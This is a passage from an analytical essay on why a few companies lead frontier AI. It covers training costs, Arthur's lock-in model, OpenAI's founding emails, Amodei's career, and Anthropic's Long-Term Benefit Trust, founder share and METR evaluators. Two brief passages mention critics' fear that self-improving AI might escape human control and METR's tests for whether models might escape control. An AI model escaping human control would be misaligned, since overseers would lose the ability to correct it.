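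The price of a training run is at most part of the explanation. A newcomer also has to pay for everything before it earns anything, and it needs people as well as chips. Researchers want to work with the most compute and the best colleagues, so new companies often have to pay extra to lure them away from the leaders, as Korinek and Vipra note. The same attraction draws researchers out of universities, and Amodei left academia for much the same reason. The share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022.

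Some start-ups had skilled staff but still could not keep up. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon did something similar with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think that rising costs were an important factor in all these deals. But they also point out that Elon Musk's xAI had one of the three best models within 17 months of its founding, which suggests that the frontier is open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts", though few people can spend that much.

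### Cheaper models behind the frontier

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that the cost of training is not a lasting barrier. Its best example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that matched one of OpenAI's reasoning models at a reported training cost of under $6 million. It also notes that in April 2024 Amodei expected training runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. The estimates for 2026 in *Sovereign by necessity?* suggest that this was too high.

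However, DeepSeek's figure left out the cost of earlier research and experiments, and the company was catching up with something OpenAI had already shown to be possible. *Sovereign by necessity?* argues that any given level of ability soon becomes cheap, but whoever waits for the price to fall is always behind. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) compares the likely result to the car market. Frontier models would be the luxury cars, bought by the minority of customers who need them, while open models that cost about a thousandth as much to develop would do most of the routine work.

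Use of AI models appears to be less concentrated than business spending on them. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much people use each company's models and got a score of about 1,150 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, roughly what a market divided equally among nine companies would score. Business spending on models scored at least 2,770 in 2025. Spending is probably more concentrated because the cheaper models get a lot of use but bring in little money.

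The economics therefore predicts few companies at the frontier and many close behind. This supports Amodei's remark about the "natural grain" of the technology and counts against the idea that the small number of leaders is an accident. But if people can do most of what they want with the cheaper models, being at the frontier gives a company less power over them.

### Why these companies: Arthur's model

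None of this explains why the leaders include Anthropic and not, say, Inflection. The economist Alfred Marshall noticed a similar puzzle in 1890. He thought that if every company's costs fall as it grows, the market will go to "whatever firm first gets a good start" (as recounted in the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*), but he could not say which firm that would be.

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), W. Brian Arthur shows how a small early advantage can decide which technology wins. He imagines two new technologies, A and B, that both improve as more people adopt them. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and nobody knows in what order the buyers will arrive.

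Suppose buyers choose between two technologies, A and B. A buyer's natural preference is worth five points, and every earlier sale of a technology makes it worth one point more. At first, everyone buys their favourite. But if enough of A's fans happen to come early, A will get six sales ahead. B's fans will then find A more useful too, because its six-point lead outweighs their five-point preference for B, and from then on everybody buys A. If B's fans come early, everybody ends up buying B. One technology is bound to get six sales ahead eventually, and it need not be the better one.

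A simpler version uses an urn that holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball without looking, each time returning it along with another ball of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the urn then has two red balls and one blue, so the chance of drawing red again is 2/3. After a second red, the chance of a third is 3/4. The chance that the first three balls match is therefore 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. If no balls were added, it would be 1/4.

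In this urn, early success makes later success more likely but doesn't usually produce a monopoly. Over time, red's share of the balls approaches a fixed value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%.

Now suppose that success counts for more, so that the odds of drawing each colour follow the squares of the numbers of balls. After one red draw, the odds in favour of red are four to one, a chance of 4/5. After two, they are nine to one, a chance of 9/10. The chance that the first three balls match rises to 4/5 × 9/10 = 0.72, and there is a 54% chance that the first colour drawn is the only one ever drawn. One colour is certain to take over in the end, but before the first draw, red and blue are equally likely to be the winner.

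### How well the model fits AI

AI companies do have some of this feedback. Revenue pays for compute, which produces a better model, which brings in more revenue. Korinek and Vipra share Amodei's worry that a leader's models will help it pull further ahead. If that effect became strong enough, the industry would be more like the second urn, and a small lead now would matter a great deal.

But other kinds of feedback are weak. *Path Dependence*, an account of Arthur's ideas by an economic historian, gives the example of railway gauges. A gauge is more useful to a railway if connecting lines also use it. Claude users get no such direct benefit from other people using Claude, and they can leave easily. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a transcript of a Bloomberg interview, Emily Chang pointed out that a developer could switch from Claude to ChatGPT or Gemini in an afternoon.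 Amodei replied that Anthropic had never relied on customers being reluctant to switch, and that the quality of the model mattered most.

OpenAI lost its early lead among business customers, which should not happen in a market that is already locked in. Arthur also assumed that nobody owned the competing technologies or could manipulate them, but AI companies own their models and can cut prices, raise money or buy more chips. When Musk founded xAI, he in effect added a large new competitor to the market.

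Arthur's idea of chance is also broader than it sounds. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), an earlier version of the paper, he imagines an island where cars have just arrived and drivers have not yet settled on a side of the road. A dog running into the road might determine which side they settle on. But he defines "small events" as those the observer doesn't know about, and says there is no need to invoke "pure chance", the phrase Fortune later used to summarise Amodei.

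A carefully considered decision inside a company can therefore be a small event, because someone who knew only the costs and the demand could not have predicted it. The people who made it may not have known what it would lead to.

### What OpenAI's founders expected

OpenAI's founders were worried about concentrated power before they had a company. In a May 2015 message to Elon Musk, included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". In 2016, Musk wrote that it would be "really bad news" if Google's AI lab DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*.

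By 2017 they also understood the economics. In a June 2017 update published by OpenAI (2024), Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and leading scientist, estimated that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. He wrote that university labs could once compete with Google because extra computers only let Google run more experiments, not bigger ones, but that this had just changed and a competitive lab now needed 10 to 100 times as much hardware. A month later, he sent Musk and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, a plan that included the instruction to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage".

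Musk then asked for a majority of the shares in a new for-profit company, and to be its chief executive. Sutskever and Brockman objected that this could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (ABC News, *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The two also reminded Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" (Futurism, *The goal of OpenAI is to make the future good*).

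OpenAI published its selection of emails while Musk was suing it, and presumably chose ones that made him look bad. But the emails were written at the time, and they show people who expected the winner to have enormous power and were trying to win, which makes it hard to call the result an accident.

The founders were much worse at predicting how it would happen. In the same plan, they expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, and the lab's main project was playing the video game Dota 2. They feared one all-powerful AI and wrote little in the emails about a handful of companies competing to sell software to businesses. These are also the founders' words, not Amodei's, though he had joined OpenAI the year before.

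### What Amodei expected

Amodei's own record supports the same conclusion. At Baidu, he had seen a speech-recognition system improve smoothly as his team made it larger. OpenAI later put him in charge of GPT-3, a language model about 100 times the size of the one before, and gave the project 50% to 60% of the company's compute, according to Big Technology. He was well placed to see how much money frontier AI would take. In Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy*, a 2024 TIME article, he said that "anyone can build it if they have enough money".

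Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020 to found a rival, Anthropic. He told investors that it had the talent to build leading models at a tenth of the usual cost, and by mid-2025 he had raised nearly $20 billion. In an early 2023 fundraising document obtained by TechCrunch, Anthropic predicted that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. The company had plainly thought about concentration and was using the prospect of it to attract investors.

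Jack Clark, another Anthropic founder, told Big Technology that the strangest thing was "how inevitable so much of it felt to people on the inside". Amodei said something similar to Bloomberg in June 2026, four months after he spoke to Kamath. He said he had been watching a smooth line on a graph and had thought Anthropic would probably overtake every other AI company in revenue and value around that time. His account fits what he and his colleagues were telling investors in 2023, although such a claim is easy to make afterwards.

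The same interview gives some support to the "almost overnight" part of his remark. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth in a year, but its revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, a rate that would multiply it by about 80 over a full year. Amodei had expected the growth but was not prepared for its speed.

Some of the founders' choices made AI less concentrated. At least three frontier companies exist partly because their founders did not trust the people who were already ahead. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because they did not want Google to win. Amodei left OpenAI because, he told Chang, he could no longer trust its leaders, and Musk founded xAI after failing to get control of OpenAI. Without those decisions, there would have been fewer companies at the frontier, although there might also have been less of a race.

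### Luck in Amodei's career

Amodei would probably not have been able to found Anthropic without a lot of luck, some of it terrible. His father died of a rare illness in 2006, which led Amodei to switch from theoretical physics to biology, and biology later led him to AI. Within four years of his father's death, a new treatment had raised the illness's survival rate from about 50% to 95%.

When Amodei applied to Baidu in 2014, the team was unsure what to do with a biologist. One member, Greg Diamos, read code Amodei had written at Stanford and urged the others to hire him. Amodei then hesitated to join OpenAI when it started, and spent ten months at Google first. He met Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and one of Anthropic's first investors, through his girlfriend, now his wife. Schmidt told Big Technology that with an investment that early "you have essentially no data", so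 he had to judge the person.

Another early investor in Anthropic was Sam Bankman-Fried, now in prison for fraud, who put in a reported $500 million from his cryptocurrency company, FTX. If FTX had collapsed a year earlier, Anthropic would have had to find a large part of its early funding elsewhere.

Amodei's phrase "a certain randomness" seems about right. Luck gave him these opportunities, but it does not explain why Diamos was impressed by his code or why Schmidt thought him brilliant. There may have been other people with similar abilities who never met someone like Schmidt. Nobody writes profiles of them, so it is difficult to know how many there were.

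### The Claude that Anthropic held back

Anthropic's decision not to release its first Claude is the best test of how much small events matter. According to Perrigo, the company had about 50 people when it finished training the model in the summer of 2022. Amodei feared that releasing it would start a race, so he chose to keep testing it internally. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. Perrigo thinks the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told him, "I suspect it was the right thing to do", but added that it was "not totally clear-cut".

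OpenAI's decision could easily have gone the other way too. Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes report that the company nearly didn't release ChatGPT. "None of us were that enamored by it," Brockman said. OpenAI's staff did not think the product was especially useful, but it made the company a household name after a rival with a similar product had decided to wait.

This looks like one of Arthur's small events, and in the consumer market it may have had the lasting effect he describes. ChatGPT still has far more users than any other chatbot. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably gave up that lead by waiting, and he told Kamath that the world probably gained a few months in return.

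But the 2022 decision did not keep Anthropic away from the frontier. The company sold its models to other businesses, which care less about how famous a chatbot is, and by June 2026 Amodei could say that it had the highest revenue of any AI company. If a mistake that cost billions of dollars can be undone within four years, early luck matters less in this part of the market than in Arthur's model. A different decision might have made Anthropic bigger sooner, but it is hard to see how it would have changed the number of companies that could afford to compete.

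The decision was deliberate, but Amodei could not have known that OpenAI would release a similar product so soon or that the public would like it so much.

### What governments did

Governments had some influence on how many companies would lead. In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. That July, American, British and European competition authorities issued a joint statement of concern about such deals. The deals stayed in place, and by mid-2025 Anthropic had raised $8 billion from Amazon and $3 billion from Google, together more than half of its funding up to then.

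Stricter enforcement might not have spread power more widely. It would have made the new companies more independent of the old ones, but it might also have left Anthropic without enough money to compete and Google with one fewer rival.

Governments have had a clearer effect on chips. American export controls have limited Chinese companies' access to the best ones, which makes it harder for them to reach the frontier. Amodei has campaigned for such controls, which also restrain some of Anthropic's competitors.

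The supply of chips was already highly concentrated. Akimitsu finds that one company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and another does nearly 90% of the specialised packaging for AI chips. American antitrust authorities can do little about this because both companies are abroad, so Akimitsu expects export controls and subsidies to matter more. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside more than $50 billion for American chipmaking, but new factories take years to build, and in the meantime the companies that had already secured their chips had an advantage.

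### Which reading of "accident" survives

Amodei's remark is easiest to defend as a claim about who is in charge. Nobody in 2015 could have predicted that Amodei, a biologist then working at Baidu, would run one of the most valuable AI companies, and a few different decisions in 2022 might have changed the ranking of the leading companies. Nobody planned an industry with four or five companies at the top, either.

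"Almost by accident" is a misleading description of the concentration itself. The cost of training made it likely that only a few companies would lead. OpenAI's founders saw this by 2017, and Anthropic was using the prospect to raise money by 2023. They may not have wanted power to be concentrated, but they knew it might be and chose to compete for it.

Some evidence could change this assessment. If Anthropic's internal papers from 2021 showed that its founders expected dozens of companies to keep up, Amodei's claim of an accident would be more believable, and the 2023 document would look more like a sales pitch. If a small company reached the frontier cheaply and stayed there for several years, costs would seem less important, and luck or government decisions would explain more of why so few companies lead today. If AI's help with research lets whichever company is ahead in 2026 extend its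 lead permanently, the events that decided the order will have mattered much more than they now seem to.

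## Whether Anthropic's own checks limit its leaders' power

Kamath was skeptical of Amodei's unease about power. He compared Amodei's humility to OpenAI's talk of having been a non-profit, and asked whether it was "par for the course" for companies that have shareholders and want a profit. He had been in the room at Davos when Amodei and Demis Hassabis talked about keeping change from coming too quickly, and he thought outsiders trusted them less after hearing such talk. He suggested that Amodei might do better to admit he was seeking a profit.

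Kamath then asked whether it was "a bit like rich people saying capitalism is bad". If they really believed it, he said, the simplest thing would be to stop accumulating wealth and nudge their friends to do the same. Amodei replied that he didn't think AI was bad, only that it needed steering. He answered the comparison but not Kamath's point about acting on one's beliefs. By the same reasoning, someone uncomfortable with concentrated power could stop accumulating it. Anthropic's public offering nine months later provides some evidence of whether its founders have done so.

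### Is Amodei sincere?

Amodei asked Kamath to judge Anthropic by its actions. According to The Singju Post, he said the company tried not to make too many promises and to keep the ones it made. His examples included holding back Claude in 2022, supporting chip policies that made some of Anthropic's own suppliers "very angry", and disagreeing in public with the US administration. He accepted that a sceptic could explain away any one of these, but thought it would be much harder to explain away all of them.

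He also said that warning about risks was "not in our commercial interest". This is partly true. Three days after the interview came out, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk because it refused to drop its limits on military use, which suggests that its stance was not just marketing. But warning people that a product may soon be dangerously powerful also signals to investors that it will be powerful. In a 2023 fundraising document, Anthropic used the prospect of an unbeatable lead to attract money.

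Anthropic also presents its caution as a selling point. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that Daniela Amodei stressed the company's "safety-first" culture in a speech at the Nasdaq hours before its shares began trading. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic wanted to "make safety something on which AI companies compete". Companies can compete on safety only if a reputation for taking the risks seriously has commercial value.

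Anthropic's October filing to go public is better evidence for Amodei. It warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. A company that used frightening warnings to impress investors would be unlikely to tone them down in a document written for investors. Still, it is uncomfortable that people deciding whether to buy the shares got a milder account than readers of Amodei's essays.

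Some of his harshest critics don't think he exaggerates the danger. On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, joined scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders in signing the "MisAnthropic Statement". The signatories object that Anthropic is racing to build self-improving AI first, even though it has warned that such AI might escape human control and leave power in very few hands. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) accuses the company of trying to "consolidate power" behind its safety branding. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic "is the most likely company to get everyone killed".

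David Sacks suspects that Amodei uses his warnings to win rules that suit Anthropic, whereas these critics want him to act as if the warnings were true. The sacrifices he has made are decent evidence that he believes what he says, but they would protect nobody if he changed his mind or someone less scrupulous replaced him. Guarding against that requires someone else who can overrule Anthropic's leaders, and the body Amodei named to Kamath is the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

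### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

The Trust owns a single share in Anthropic, called the Class T share. It earns no money and has no vote on ordinary shareholder business. But it lets the trustees elect and remove the directors who hold a majority of the authorised seats on Anthropic's board, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The board supervises Amodei as chief executive, so the trustees have indirect power over him.

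There are five trustees' seats, and four people held them when Anthropic filed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists them:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve
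- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security

Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested, with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of these four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That is a serious weakness if the trustees have to decide whether a model is dangerous, but it matters less if they have to notice an executive gathering too much power. Bernanke, who ran an institution designed to be independent of politicians, seems well suited to the second task.

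*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a statement by Anthropic that trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Amodei therefore can't simply replace a trustee he dislikes. But nobody outside the Trust chooses its members, so it doesn't give the public the kind of say that Amodei told Kamath people should have.

The board had seven seats in early October. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The Trust was entitled to four directors but had only three: Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

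One empty seat left the board with three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and loops reports that the chief executive breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest. For about five months, Amodei could have won a vote against all of the Trust's directors if his sister and Razavi had supported him. There is no evidence that this happened, and the trustees could have prevented it by filling the seat. But the Trust is supposed to restrain the chief executive, so it probably should not have left him with the casting vote for that long.

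*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes from the filing that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They do not approve new models or decide what Claude will refuse to do. They can give advice, and Anthropic must tell them in advance about certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. If the trustees object, they must either persuade their directors to act or replace those directors.

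### Who can change the Trust

When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said that large enough majorities of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company intended this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong. loops found no such override in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, and concluded that it must be in the Trust's own agreement. Anthropic had not published that agreement by 7 October, so outsiders could not check how large a majority it required.

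After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. This is probably the most important limit on the Trust's power. The founders cannot overrule it alone, so the trustees are safe from being overruled as long as enough employees support them.

Anthropic's employees may be harder to win over than those of most companies, since many joined because of its mission. But unlike the trustees, they have a financial stake in the company because they own shares. If the trustees wanted to stop a very profitable model, employees who supported them would be acting against their own financial interests.

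OpenAI provides a discouraging precedent. Its non-profit board had the authority to dismiss Sam Altman and did so in November 2023, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. OpenAI's employees had no formal vote, whereas Anthropic's now have a special class of shares that lets them vote on certain limited decisions.

### The founders' new share

When Amodei spoke to Kamath in February, he and the other founders had no special voting rights. A plan to give them such rights became public in August, when The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* described it as a way to shield them from outside shareholders' pressure. In September, the company was asking its shareholders to approve the change, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026).

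The result is five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, up to 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
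| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

There is only one Class F share, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock. The seven founders decide by majority how to vote it, so any four can control Anthropic's general shareholder votes, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. The founders are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Anthropic justifies the arrangement by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That claim is close to what Kamath asked Amodei about himself, a question Amodei never quite answered.

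Amodei had described the Trust as "some check on what one single person is doing". The founders' company is also a check of that kind, because he needs three of the other six founders to agree with him. If no majority agrees, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. However, one of the six is his sister and all of them left OpenAI to start Anthropic with him, so they are more likely than strangers to share his blind spots.

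The founders' control has no fixed end date, but it ends once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. Most of the founders are in their thirties or forties, so their control could last for decades. If only three were left, two of them would be a majority and could decide any general vote at one of the world's most valuable companies. Once the founders' control ends, public shareholders would decide those votes, and the Trust would still choose most of the board.

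### Who would win

If Amodei wanted to release a new model and the Trust's directors wanted to delay it, the board would decide. With all seven seats full, the Trust's four directors would win four to three if they voted together. If one of their seats were empty, the vote could be tied and Amodei would win, assuming the tie-breaking rule from before the offering still applies.

Suppose public shareholders want to replace Daniela Amodei as a director after a fall in the share price. She does not hold one of the Trust's seats, so the decision would go to a general vote in which the Trust cannot take part. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes, so they could keep her even if every other shareholder opposed her.

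A takeover would be different, because a merger normally needs the approval of both the board and the shareholders. If a larger company offered twice the market price for Anthropic, the Trust's directors could vote against the offer on the board, and the founders could vote against it as shareholders. Public shareholders who wanted to accept could not force the sale through.

The hardest case would be an attempt to dismiss Amodei. The Trust's four directors could remove him as chief executive, and he could hardly break a tie about his own job. But the founders could use their share to keep him on the board and ask employees to help them overrule the Trust. Whether he stayed out would then depend more on whom the staff believed than on the board vote.

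So the Trust can restrain Amodei when its seats are full, the directors it appoints are willing to oppose him and the employees don't take his side. That is a stronger check than most chief executives face. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls a majority of the votes at Meta, and no independent trust appoints its board. But the Trust would probably be weakest in a crisis that the founders and staff saw as an attack on the company.

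### Giving away shares without giving away votes

Each of the seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. The pledge is impressive by Kamath's original test, which was about wealth, but it has almost no effect on the founders' control of the company.

In an ordinary company with one vote per share, giving away shares means giving away votes. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. He also reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund. That implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares, so each founder owns about 1.4% of Anthropic and all seven own about 10%. (In August, Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026) put Amodei's own stake at about 2%.)

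If the founders gave away 80% of their shares, they would own about 2% of the company and still have 50.1% of the general vote. Lichtenberg writes that a founder could give away 98% and keep a say over the controlling share. If all seven founders did so, they would together own about 0.2% of Anthropic and still outvote all other shareholders.

One can defend this as a way to make giving easier. A charity that receives shares will usually sell many of them, and the votes then go to whoever buys them. Founders who feared losing the company to a hedge fund would have a good reason to put off giving, and the Class F share removes it.

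However, Amodei's January essay called on the leaders of the AI boom to be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power". The pledge covers their wealth, but within ten months of the essay, the founders had arranged to have more formal power over Anthropic than when he wrote it. He could answer that the power will eventually pass to other people, but the founders largely decide when that happens.

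### The evaluators' right to publish

Trustees can only act on what they know, and most of what they know about Anthropic probably comes from Anthropic. Outside evaluators might tell them more. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, much the same access as its own employees.

METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the reports. It is reasonable to redact things like security details and customers' data, but the right to redact could become a problem if Anthropic interpreted "narrow" too loosely. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. The strongest protection therefore depends on a handful of people from one organisation, inside a company that Nolan says has more than 5,000 employees.

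The evaluators can't stop a model's release or remove an executive, and no law yet requires Anthropic to keep them. Amodei's November proposals would require frontier companies to give evaluators access. For now, the evaluators' reports are most useful to people who can act on them, above all the trustees. A damning report from METR would make it much harder for the Trust's directors to do nothing, and harder for the founders to persuade employees that the trustees had misunderstood.

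METR specialises in testing what AI models can do and whether they might escape control. Such tests might never detect an executive using a safe, obedient model to influence politicians.

### For and against founder control

The best argument for the founders' share is that shareholders may punish a company for being careful. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, but by 28 November its value had fallen much closer to $1 trillion. Two days later, Amodei published his plan for pacing AI, and the company was delaying the training of its next model. Investors who had just lost that much money could easily have demanded a chief executive who would move faster, but they didn't have the votes to appoint one.

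The delay is also some evidence that the founders will use their freedom as they promised. Mowshowitz had concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would do nothing to slow down on its own except accept embedded evaluators. A month later, Anthropic slowed down a little without waiting for its rivals.

Figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, cited by Lichtenberg, offer weaker support. Technology companies that have gone public since 1980 with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This suggests that founder control doesn't usually ruin investors, but the most promising companies may be the ones whose founders can insist on it, and the figures don't measure safety.

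A better reply to the argument about shareholders is that Anthropic already had the Trust. Trustees who choose most of the board can protect a careful chief executive from impatient investors without giving him or his colleagues extra votes. The founders' share adds protection only if investors might otherwise vote to weaken the Trust. That is a real danger if a large enough majority can do so, and the founders' 50.1% should make it much harder. But their share doesn't protect the Trust from the founders themselves, whom it is supposed to restrain.

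Founder control lets Anthropic's founders ignore shareholders who want faster growth, but it doesn't remove the pressure to compete with rivals such as OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz, the company told investors that its core plan was to have AI improve itself, and that it would lose to rivals if the plan failed.

The strongest objection is that the arrangement depends on the founders remaining wise. It protects them from well-meaning shareholders, such as a pension fund that thinks they have become reckless, as much as from shareholders with bad motives. Amodei himself argues for checks because nobody should have to rely on the good character of a few people who control powerful AI, and he has applied that argument to governments and other companies.

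Anthropic could have protected itself from short-term investors in ways that fit this view better. It could have given the 50.1% to the Trust, or let the trustees cancel the founders' share if they lost confidence in the founders. It could also have made that share expire after, say, seven years unless the other shareholders voted to renew it. Each of these would have kept hedge funds out of the decisions while still allowing someone outside the founders' circle to take the power back.
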